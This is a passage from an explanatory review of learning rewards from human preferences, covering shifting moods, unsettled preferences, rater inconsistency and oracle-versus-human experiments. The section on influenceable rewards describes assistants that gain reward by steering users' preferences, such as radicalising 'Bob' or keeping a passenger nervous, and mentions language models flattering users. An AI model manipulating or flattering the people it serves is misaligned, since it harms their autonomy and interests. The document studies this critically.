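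Four options aren't enough because they give fewer frequencies than there are unknowns. With n options, each of the two rewards has n − 1 unknown scores, because only differences matter. The share of time spent in each mood adds one more unknown, for a total of 2n − 1. Each pair of options gives one frequency, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four options therefore give 6 frequencies for 7 unknowns, while five give 10 for 9.

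The theorem assumes the learner has the exact frequencies, which no real person can supply. If the moods split 51:49, the learner has to distinguish 51% from 49% to tell the two passengers apart, which takes thousands of answers. The theorem also covers only two rewards. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for a related choice model and leaves larger mixtures open. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) shows that in a related model, where each answer is a numerical difference, pairwise data can't identify a mixture of three.

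One remedy is to collect several comparisons while the person is in the same mood. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) asks people to rank a set of trajectories instead of comparing two. Bıyık sets out the underlying model, which assumes that the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on, using one reward throughout. A single ranking of all four manoeuvres in the example would show which preferences go together.

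### How reward dynamics works

Basu and colleagues instead try to predict which mood the passenger will be in. They call each mood a mode and give it its own weights, w₁ or w₂ in their experiments. Within a mode, the passenger answers according to the standard choice model. What the passenger has just experienced affects the next mode:

P(next mode is j | current mode is i, trajectory) ∝ G_ij × exp(u_j·φ)

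Here φ lists the features of the trajectory that has just ended, and the weights u_j determine how strongly those features favour mode j. The designer supplies G, which describes the natural tendency to switch from one mode to another. For example, G can allow a defensive driver to become neutral but not to switch directly to aggressive. If G allows no switching, the passenger stays in the initial mode.

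The experiments used two modes, with every switch equally possible. For the passenger in the example, the formula then reduces to

P(hurried) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·φ))

where α is u for the hurried mode minus u for the nervous mode. Suppose α = (−0.3, 0.3). After crawling behind the van, which scores 1 for speed and 6 for clearance, the passenger is hurried with a probability of 82%. After squeezing past it, which scores 6 and 1, the probability is 18%.

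The learner uses hierarchical queries to find w₁, w₂ and α. Each query begins with a clip that sets the mood and requires no answer. The passenger then chooses between two ways the drive could continue, and a second comparison follows from that choice. Each query therefore yields two answers, each given after a known experience.

The known experience separates the modes. If the learner asks the van question after a clip of crawling, the example passenger chooses to overtake 81% of the time, compared with 19% after a clip of squeezing past. An indifferent passenger would choose to overtake 50% of the time after either clip.

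With these settings, the current mode has dropped out of the switching formula. A furious passenger and a calm one who watch the same clip are equally likely to be calm afterwards. It follows that the probability of both answers is just a product:

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁ | opening clip) × P(a₂ | trajectory chosen in the first comparison)

Each factor on the right is an average over the two modes, so the pair of answers, unlike a ranking, carries no extra information from being given in one mood. An ordinary comparison after a mood-setting clip would work equally well, and the main advantage of the chained format is that it avoids showing another clip. A model in which bad moods last would need the more general form of G.

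Swapping the names of the two modes leaves every predicted answer unchanged, so the learner's belief would split between two equivalent versions of the same model. Basu and colleagues prevent this by requiring a particular switching weight to be larger in mode 1 than in mode 2. They choose queries by volume removal, applied to the four possible pairs of answers.

### Tests on simulated users

Convergence in the simulations was measured by the average cosine between learned and true weights, separately for w₁, w₂ and α. An oracle in this setting has to change modes as well as answer questions. It always chooses the more probable answer and the more probable next mode, so the example passenger would be hurried every time after crawling.

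The initial experiment used five oracle users and random feature values that did not have to correspond to any possible drive. All three sets of weights converged over 600 iterations with randomly chosen queries. Basu and colleagues then moved to driving, with five features and a pool of 10,000 random queries. They compared active with random query selection for oracle users, again over 600 iterations, and averaged the results over five sets of true weights. Active selection sped up the learning of w₂. The researchers count this as support for their hypothesis that active selection speeds up the learning of reward dynamics, but the support is modest because only one of the two modes showed a clear gain.

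They also simulated five noisy users for up to 2,000 iterations. The algorithm still learned w₁, w₂ and α, although α converged slowly. With two comparisons per query, 2,000 iterations would require 4,000 answers. At half a minute per query, a person would need almost 17 hours.

Another test varied how often the simulated user was in each mode, while the learner kept assuming that both were equally likely. The learner still learned both sets of weights, and it learned a mode faster if the user was in it more often. For a real passenger, this would make a rare mood the slowest to learn, even if that is when the car's driving matters most to them.

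### Ten real people

Basu and colleagues then recruited ten participants. The researchers first learned general reward dynamics from 50 hierarchical queries and used the result as a starting belief for each participant, so that nobody had to begin by ruling out illegal driving. After the learning stage, participants rated trajectories on a seven-point scale for the statement "I would like to ride this car".

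Each rating question showed a clip intended to set the mood, then five possible continuations. Two were optimal for the participant's learned rewards, two for distorted copies of those rewards, and one for a more heavily randomised reward. Participants rated the continuations from the two learned rewards significantly higher than the others. The researchers had limited how much they distorted the weights for staying on the road and avoiding collisions, so this result was not trivial.

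However, the two learned rewards were nearly the same. Their average rewards differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the participant. People sometimes rated one higher and sometimes the other, and their ratings did not differ significantly by mode.

The percentage is weak evidence that the rewards were similar, because it compares what w₁ and w₂ give for the average features of a drive. The passenger in the opening example has two rewards with nothing in common, but the difference would be 0% if the average drive scored 3.5 for both speed and clearance. Each participant's two sets of weights pointed in broadly the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

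Basu and colleagues offer two explanations. Legal driving occupies a very small part of the space of possible rewards, so most of the queries went into finding that part, and distinguishing two modes within it would take more queries. Their simulator may also have been too unrealistic to make anyone angry or frustrated. Both are plausible, but the ten participants may also have had stable preferences, and the study can't show whether the method missed changes or there were none.

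The study also lacked the most important comparison, with a single reward learned from the same participants. The paper argues that reward dynamics matches people better than a static reward does, but the ratings only show that the learned rewards beat distorted ones, so a good single reward might have done just as well.

The simulations show that the algorithm can recover two modes if the user has them and switches between them as the model assumes. In the initial experiment, the researchers drew the two sets of weights independently, so the two sets will usually have pointed in quite different directions. A simulation with two nearly identical modes would have better predicted the results with people.

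### Standards that shift as the system improves

Some changes build up over a session, unlike passing moods. A person who watches a robot learn may praise any sensible attempt at first and expect results later. Ji and Chen (2025) study this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using feedback that people gave in real time, as a number between −1 and 1, while watching a program learn a game. The feedback was recorded in an earlier project, GUIDE, in which 50 people each spent 5 minutes on a bowling game, 10 on a treasure hunt and 10 on hide-and-seek.

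Ji and Chen plotted similar moments of play close together and coloured them by the feedback they received. Near-identical moments often got very different feedback, though this was less obvious in bowling. Ji and Chen take this as support for shifting standards, but the plots don't show a trend over time, and inattention could produce the same inconsistency. Each moment also consisted of only three consecutive images. Someone who had watched the whole game might reasonably praise a move into an unexplored corner and criticise the same move later, when the corner was known to be empty.

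Their remedy, Pref-GUIDE Individual, compares marks only with other marks from the same few seconds. Suppose a viewer gives aimless wandering 0.6 and heading for the treasure 0.9 in the first minute, but gives them −0.2 and 0.3 in the eighth. Early wandering has a higher mark than late progress, which would mislead a model trained to predict the marks. Within each minute, though, heading for the treasure has the higher mark. The method takes ten consecutive marks, covering 5 seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons. It counts two marks as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the feedback range.

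This corrects for a viewer who becomes stricter about everything, but not for one whose order of preference reverses, as the switching passenger's does, because comparisons from different windows would then contradict each other.

A variant called Pref-GUIDE Voting also deals with differences between people. It trains one reward model per viewer, has all 50 models vote on each pair of clips, and trains a final model on the share of votes.

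After the human feedback ended, the researchers continued training the programs with the learned rewards, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. The earlier project had found that the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests gave better guidance, so the researchers reported that group's results separately. With feedback from this group, the individual method beat GUIDE, which predicts the marks directly, in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it scored slightly below GUIDE on the treasure hunt. Voting did best with both groups, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it beat a reward that experts had designed by hand.

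Removing the 5-second window made the results worse. This is better evidence of changing standards than the plots are, because comparing early marks with late ones should do little harm if the marks were equally noisy throughout.

These results come from real people's feedback, so they are more informative about transfer than tests with simulated drift. But the researchers reused recordings, so nobody responded to the new method's behaviour. The method was also scored on success in a game, where everyone has much the same goal. Voting works well there because the viewers' disagreements are mostly errors. If 50 passengers voted on how closely to follow the car in front, the result would suit the average passenger but could override the preference of the one in the car.

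### People who are still finding out what they like

A passenger's requests can also change because they are still learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options (arms) whose average payoffs they don't know. In each round, the person requests an option, the robot decides which option to carry out, and the person experiences the payoff. The robot sees only the requests. The person's beliefs about the average payoffs change with experience, although the averages themselves stay fixed.

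If the person already knows the payoffs and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can simply carry out whatever the person has requested most often. It will then make only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the process runs. But Chan and colleagues prove that the same strategy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning the payoffs.

A passenger can end up in this position after one bad ride. Suppose they know that calm driving pleases them 50% of the time. Brisk driving would please them 70% of the time, but they have never tried it. They request it once, and there is a 30% chance that they dislike the ride. If they do, they request calm driving from then on. If the car follows the most common request, and the latest one in a tie, it never drives briskly again, so the passenger never gets a reason to reconsider. A learner that assumes the passenger already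 knows their preferences treats the brisk request as a mistake, and each later request makes it more confident that they prefer calm driving.

The robot can remedy this by trying every option now and then, less often over time, and otherwise following the most common request. Chan and colleagues prove that the share of poor choices then falls to zero if the person most often requests whatever has worked best so far.

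They tested the idea on simulated people with four options and 50 rounds, each ending in success (1) or failure (0). The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total number of successes compared with the person acting alone.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
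| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| At random, in proportion to each option's chance of being best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences was worse than no robot. With three of the five kinds of learner, it also gave the true payoffs a lower probability density after five requests than before seeing any. The robot was not worse than no robot when the learner used the upper-credible-limit strategy, which is the one other researchers have used to model how people behave in such problems. The harm to real people might therefore be smaller than the other rows of the table suggest.

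The simulated person who switched after every failure learned poorly alone but was the easiest to help. Each request revealed whether the last round had gone well, so the robot could work out the payoffs and performed almost as well as the best unassisted strategy. A learning algorithm that assumes fixed preferences would treat the same switches as noise, because they are informative only to an algorithm with the right explanation for them.

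The simulated person in the top row benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model of how they learn. Each of the four wrong models of learning left them worse off than they would have been with no help. No real people took part, which Chan and colleagues name as a significant limitation.

### Preferences that the system changes

A car that makes its passenger take an occasional brisk ride is influencing the passenger's preferences. In the bandit problem, this influence is easy to justify because fixed payoffs determine whether the new opinion is better than the old one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider cases without such a standard in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a system's actions can change the person's reward function, and the change may be good according to one reward function but bad according to another.

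Their main example is Bob, whose assistant can expose him to conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. If the assistant adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure, the total is −100 after the first, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. Exposure therefore has a positive total once the assistant plans at least three steps ahead. A theorem generalises this to cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the person would be more satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

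Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. Clickbait pleases users now but reduces their trust later, so a system is rewarded for avoiding it only if its objective covers more than the next click.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which reward function should count, and find problems with all of them. The table lists five of them. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it.

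| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | The assistant turns Bob into a believer |
| The person at the end | The assistant does so even when planning one step ahead |
| The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the assistant keeps him one; it also makes Derek a poet |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The assistant still makes Derek a poet, and it can't aim for better preferences than he would have developed anyway |
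| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as if the system did nothing | In Bob's case, the assistant may do nothing at all |

They argue that common methods already make this choice without stating it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the top row. Training a language model on people's judgements of its finished responses resembles the row below, which may help explain why such models flatter people. The arguments rest on small constructed examples, so they show that an incentive exists but not how often real systems act on it. Changing the story can also change the verdict, even when the mathematics stays the same. For example, if Bob's assistant were teaching him to enjoy something worthwhile, many people would want it to continue.

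Preference learning for cars has this problem too. The opening clip in a hierarchical query is meant to set the passenger's mood, so a learner that selects queries also selects moods. It does this to gain information, but a car that used the learned reward dynamics to plan could do it to gain reward. Suppose traffic limits the speed score to 3 but allows a clearance score of 6. The car then earns 3 more units on every stretch when the passenger is nervous instead of hurried, so it has an incentive to keep them nervous if it can do so while sacrificing little reward. Requiring the car to do no worse than one that does nothing is hard to apply, because a car in traffic can't do nothing.

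An ordinary oracle user can't reveal this problem, because the user's reward stays the same whatever the car does. Basu and colleagues' simulated users do change mood in response to what they see, so an experimenter could use them to check whether a planning car exploits those changes. But the experimenter would first have to decide which mood's reward to use to score the car.

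## Answers given without a settled preference

A passenger who switches between moods still has a preference in each mood. Unlike an oracle user, a passenger who has never thought about following distance may have no preference to report, but will still pick a clip.

### Non-attitudes, constructed preferences and incomplete preferences

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. The idea comes from survey research. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply it to the human ratings that train chatbots. They cite a 1964 study of public opinion in which Philip Converse found only low correlations between people's answers to the same political questions at different times. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

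A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, based on whatever the question draws attention to. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to a 1995 paper by Paul Slovic. One sign of this is that people may choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. A car could therefore learn opposite rewards from the same passenger depending on whether it asked for comparisons or marks out of ten.

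A person's preferences are incomplete if they neither rank one option above the other nor find the two equally good. Slightly improving one option helps distinguish incompleteness from indifference. Suppose an undecided passenger accepts one trajectory as better only if it scores higher under both the hurried weights (0.8, 0.6) and the cautious weights (0.6, 0.8). Overtaking the van scores higher under the hurried weights but lower under the cautious ones. This is still true if overtaking becomes slightly faster and its speed score rises from 6 to 6.5, so the passenger remains undecided. A passenger with weights (0.7, 0.7) is indifferent at first, because both trajectories are worth 4.9, but prefers overtaking after the same improvement. The standard choice model gives every trajectory a single value, so it can represent indifference but not incomplete preferences.

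### People who vary their answers on purpose

In 1969, Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles 20 times each, and many gave different answers to the same pair. The usual explanations are that their preferences fluctuated or that they had stable preferences but made mistakes. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2017) tested whether people also vary their answers deliberately.

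Eighty students repeatedly answered the same ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. Each lottery paid one of four equally likely amounts, in tokens worth 5 cents. At first the repeats were far apart and came without warning. Later, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would. Only one choice, picked at random, counted for payment, so nobody could gain by varying their answers to spread the risk.

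When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question. When the repeats came in a row, 71% still did. For six of the ten questions, the table shows the share of students who changed their answer when the repeats were far apart.

| One lottery pays | The other pays | Difference in average payout | Changed their answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17, 17, 18 or 18 | Always 17 | 0.5 | 6% |
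| Always 98 | Always 103 | 5 | 0% |
| 23, 23, 30 or 30 | 5, 5, 5 or 31 | 15 | 3% |
| 38, 38, 38 or 77 | 16, 16, 94 or 94 | 7.25 | 39% |
| 10, 10, 90 or 90 | 32, 45, 45 or 56 | 5.5 | 45% |
| 13, 30, 51 or 81 | 19, 32, 38 or 86 | 0 | 51% |

Students wavered when each lottery had its own attractions, and hardly ever when one was clearly better. The size of the difference in average payout mattered much less. When the difference was 7.25, 39% of students wavered. If the reward were simply the average payout and every student had the same β, this would imply that about 75% waver when the difference is 0.5. Only 6% did, because the first lottery in that pair plainly never pays less than the second. Adjusting for each student's aversion to risk didn't explain the pattern either. This fits the suggestion from Basu and colleagues' pilot that a question can be easy despite a small reward gap if few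 features conflict.

When the repeats were far apart, students could also pay one token to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Almost all who had switched between consecutive repeats reported it in a questionnaire, and 79% said they had done it deliberately, typically to hedge. In short follow-up experiments with consecutive repeats, half the participants switched when the stakes were ten times higher, 34% switched in a choice between earlier and later payments, and 42% switched in a choice about dividing money between people.

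The argument that switching is deliberate depends on preferences staying fixed between consecutive copies of a question. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out preferences fluctuating even then. Announcing the repeats may also have encouraged people to vary their answers. The coin is better evidence of deliberate switching because it cost money, although fewer than a third of the students ever chose it. When Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose mixtures of lotteries, many did, and those who preferred mixtures tended to vary their answers more in repeated choices. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022), a review of such studies, relates the wish to randomise to incomplete preferences, among other explanations.

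Agranov and Ortoleva explain hedging with a model in which a person has several utility functions and values each option by the least favourable one. In a simplified version for the undecided passenger, overtaking is worth 5.4 with the hurried weights and 4.4 with the cautious ones, while staying behind is worth 4.4 and 5.4 respectively. The passenger therefore values each trajectory at 4.4. But choosing each half the time averages 4.9 with either set of weights, so the passenger does better by mixing.

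A learner that sees this even split infers that speed and clearance matter equally. With β = 1, it then predicts that the passenger would choose the slightly faster overtaking manoeuvre 59% of the time. The passenger's best mix would use it only 48% of the time, because the extra speed helps most under the weights that already favoured overtaking.

### People who know that they are unsure

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, measured people's doubts about their own decisions directly. In one task, participants saw a lottery and entered the sure amount of money they considered equally valuable. On the next screen, they stated how certain they were, in percent, that they really valued the lottery within 50 cents of that amount. Their cognitive uncertainty was 100% minus this answer.

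In lottery-valuation tasks, participants expressed some uncertainty about more than 80% of their decisions. Those who were less certain also gave more variable answers when they saw the same problem again. People often seem to know that they are unsure when asked, which eases Li and colleagues' concern about people who don't notice that they can't judge a pair of clips. A car could easily show a similar question after each comparison, though judging clips of driving may differ from valuing lotteries.

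Uncertainty also biased the answers. In Enke and Graeber's model, the average answer is

λ × (best answer for this person) + (1 − λ) × (default answer)

where λ is lower if the problem is harder to think through. Suppose the default is $10 and λ is 0.5. A lottery that is really worth $18 to someone gets an average answer of $14, and one worth $2 gets $6. The difference between them shrinks from $16 to $8, and no amount of repetition restores it. The experiments fit this model: less certain participants responded less to the probability of winning, and when the researchers made the problem harder by writing probabilities as algebraic expressions, both uncertainty and the pull towards the middle increased. If something similar happens with driving clips, and clearance is harder to judge than speed, the learner could conclude that clearance matters less than it does.

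Enke and Graeber caution that the measure doesn't show whether someone is in doubt because they find the arithmetic hard, misperceive the numbers or don't know what they want. Their model also assumes that each person has a best answer to find, so it can't distinguish a passenger who struggles to work out their preference from one who has none.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A person who decides by whatever stands out can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern economists call intransitive. For example, a passenger might compare trajectories on one feature at a time, with each of three features equally likely to catch their attention.

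| Trajectory | Speed | Clearance | Smoothness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on speed and clearance, B beats C on speed and smoothness, and C beats A on clearance and smoothness. Two times in three, therefore, the passenger prefers A to B, and the same rate holds for B over C and for C over A.

No single reward can reproduce this. With β = 1, winning two times in three requires a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the circle would have to add up to 2.08, but

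(R_A − R_B) + (R_B − R_C) + (R_C − R_A) = 0

whatever the rewards are. After 100 comparisons of each pair, A has about 67 wins against B and 33 against C, for a total of 100. B and C also have 100 each. As in the example of the dark clip, total wins decide the ranking, so the best fit gives all three trajectories the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Three million comparisons would give the same result, only with more confidence.

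As with the earlier convergence problems, comparing predicted and observed frequencies would reveal the misfit. For each pair, 67 wins out of 100 is more than three standard deviations from the predicted 50. But a learner that uses only its own uncertainty will treat the passenger as indifferent, and a query-selection rule based on ensemble disagreement will stop selecting these pairs once all the networks predict 50%.

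The choice of questions can also create a ranking where none exists. If the learner asks about A and B four times as often as about each of the other pairs, the fitted rewards are about 0.23 for A, 0 for C and −0.23 for B. The fitted model predicts that A will beat C 56% of the time, although the passenger prefers C to A two times in three. If the learner asked most often about C and A instead, C would rank first.

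A circular pattern doesn't prove that the passenger lacks a settled preference. A passenger with three equally common moods, each with a firm ranking, would produce the same frequencies: A, B, C in one mood, B, C, A in another, and C, A, B in the third. Two-thirds is the highest frequency that moods alone can produce for all three pairs. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so with moods alone their frequencies can total at most 200%. If each were 75%, the total would be 225%, so the passenger must at least sometimes be judging in a way that depends on the pair.

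In either case, none of the three trajectories is best. Whichever one the car picks, there is another that the passenger would choose over it two times in three.

### When people rate the same thing differently

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing data sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

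Both figures probably include many sensible answers. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts or replies weren't identical, so the person may have had a reason to score them differently. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% were inconsistent, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%.

The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests. In four of them, the researchers judged one request to be worse, for example because it targeted younger children. Their counts imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, a person had scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

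The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent provide a cleaner test. A person's two scores differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of cases, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Wording had a consistent effect on the reactor pair, with one version averaging 15 points higher than the other. For a pair about security research, the averages were almost the same (48 and 49), even though 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. Averaging over many people would remove the scatter in the security pair but not the effect of wording in the reactor pair.

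Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person had scored an identical prompt and reply from the same chatbot. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
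| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that merely repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The repeated scores are solid evidence of instability, but the labels rest largely on the researchers' judgement. They classified a case as a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a reasonable preference that would explain the scores. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified this way. The researchers present this pattern as support for the classification, but that is partly circular, because the type of content was one of the things they considered when classifying. The "Hello" scores could also reflect uncertainty about how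 to use the scale, which isn't quite the same as having no preference. Someone might give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, 50 because it's unremarkable, or 10 because it contains nothing useful.

The 44 cases also come only from pairs that differed by at least 15 points. The 57% is therefore a share of selected inconsistent cases, not an estimate of how often people in general rate without a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

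### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on what is harmful. They no longer used repeated items for this. Instead, they took the spread of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, and divided it by the spread for random sets of prompts that the same person had scored. The half of the raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated a common practice in which five people rate each prompt and the majority decides. They report that filtering out the raters with high ratios flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. (The appendix counts 17 flipped prompts when only the low-ratio raters remain and 11 when only the high-ratio raters do, but doesn't show how the percentage follows from these.)

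A rater can have a wide spread of scores and still be consistent. Someone who thinks each of five privacy requests is worse than the last might score them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, while someone who draws no distinctions might give all five 100. The filter would tend to keep the second rater, who also gives higher scores, and this may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The flips show that a verdict from five people depends heavily on who they are, but they are weaker evidence that the excluded raters lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

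### Weak preferences, richer noise models and inattention

Variable answers can still be worth learning from. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a choice model with a finite β can represent it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the same model also fits answers that reflect no preference and answers that depend on the wording or order of the options. The harm from a non-attitude depends on how the person picks. If they choose at random, their answers split evenly and the learner correctly infers that they prefer neither option. If they always choose the clip on the left, or the one with the nicer scenery, the learner infers a preference they don't have.

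Another reply is that better statistics can handle these problems, for example by giving each person and each question its own noise parameters. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different problems need different remedies, and that researchers should exclude non-attitudes but rewrite confusing questions. Both approaches need the same extra data. A noise model can estimate the effect of wording only if some people have answered the same question in different words, and most data sets for training language models contain few repeated or reworded items.

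Some of the instability may come from inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among people who pass attention checks. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the instability, but a person can pass a check and lose concentration ten minutes later. In the researchers' own artefact cases, people gave middling or high scores to a reply that only repeated the question, which looks like this kind of lapse. The researchers also accept that preferences are probably stable when one reply is clearly better, as is the case in much of what people label.

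### What repeated questions can reveal

The simplest diagnostic is test-retest consistency, or how often a person gives the same answer when a question comes back. If someone chooses A with probability p each time, independently, two answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

| Passenger | Chance of choosing A | Same answer twice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference, picks at random | 50% | 50% |
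| Hurried, asked about the van (gap of 1, β = 1) | 73% | 61% |
| Hurried, asked about an easy pair (gap of 5, β = 1) | 99.3% | 98.6% |

The hurried passenger has a real preference about the van, but 20 repeats would produce only about 12 matches on average, versus 10 for someone who picks at random. Chance often causes a difference that large. Repeating an easy question is much more informative, because a passenger who answers it inconsistently either made a mistake or has no preference of the kind the learner assumed.

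Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and say that an estimate for one person needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. That added cost is small when each person rates 2,000 items, but in a robotics study with 40 questions per person, 20 repeats would take up half the session.

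Other checks change something that shouldn't affect the answer. Rewording a question tests for constructed preferences, and swapping the order of the options catches people who always pick the one on the left. Comparing answers to different questions about the same value shows whether a person's views are consistent. None of these checks detects a person who consistently answers a different question from the one the researcher meant. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check. Interviewing people about how they understood the question may be the only way to detect the difference.

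### What people believe the car can do

Answers can also depend on beliefs that the learner never asks about. Overtaking the van is worth one unit more to the hurried passenger than staying behind. If a crash would reduce their reward by 50 units, they will want the car to overtake only if they think the risk of a crash is below 2%. Two passengers with the same reward function can therefore give opposite answers if only one of them trusts the car to overtake safely.

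In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's answers. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair had a faster drive that would be dangerous if the car performed it badly and a slower drive that left more room for error. All the clips showed legal driving.

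People who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious drives than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group after attention checks and balancing, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Leaving out hesitant answers reduces noise, but hesitant people may be the ones a video sways most.

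An oracle user has no beliefs about the learner, so an ordinary simulation leaves this effect out. Dandekar and colleagues added it to a simulated teacher that guided a program past dangerous cells on a grid. When the program had a 50% chance of moving at random, its average return was −7.4 with a teacher that took this into account and −8.5 with one that assumed perfect control. But when the chance was 10%, the teacher that assumed perfect control got better results, with an average return of 3.1 against 1.5. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about a system's known limitations before they answer. This might make passengers' answers better suited to the car they are in, but the result at 10% shows that more accurate beliefs don't always lead to better training.

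## Experiments with real people

The most direct way to check whether an oracle experiment holds for people is to repeat it with people answering the questions, but researchers often don't. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2025) surveys 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding those on language models. Fewer than half reported tests on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts. Where the survey lists the number of participants, the median is 19.

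Most researchers who replace the oracle with people assign them a goal, such as "walk", and still measure performance with the oracle's engineered reward so that they can compare the two sets of results. Participants then judge which clip comes closer to somebody else's goal. Researchers can instead ask people what they want themselves, as Basu and colleagues did with driving, but then there is no true reward to score the results against.

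### Fifty people in place of an oracle

In early work on training deep networks from preferences, Christiano and colleagues (2017) compared human and simulated answers. People's answers worked better on some tasks than on others, but the researchers didn't investigate why. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared the two more systematically in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024).

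The experiments used a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Each task had three policies, one trained on an oracle's answers, one on people's answers and one directly on the engineered reward. The robot explored for the first 10,000 steps without feedback. The learner then collected ten rounds of comparisons, one every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000. It trained its reward model on 100 pairs of clips from each round. The robot then kept practising with the final reward model until step 500,000.

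Fifty people judged each pair. They read a description of the task and chose the first clip, the second clip, "equal" or "cannot tell". The majority answer became the label. The researchers sent out 200 pairs per round to be sure of having 100 usable ones, and discarded those that most people couldn't judge (never more than 27). In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

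The score is the engineered reward that a policy earns, divided by the amount earned by the policy trained directly on that reward. A score of 1 means that learning from answers worked as well as training directly on the reward. Each cell gives the score with people's answers, then the score with the oracle's.

| Task | After the first round only | Average up to the last round | Average after the last round |
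| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Policies trained by people and by the oracle performed almost equally well until the questions stopped. After that, the oracle-trained policies did better on all three tasks. The gap was by far the largest on standing, where the policy trained by people hardly improved.

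### Why people led early and fell behind late

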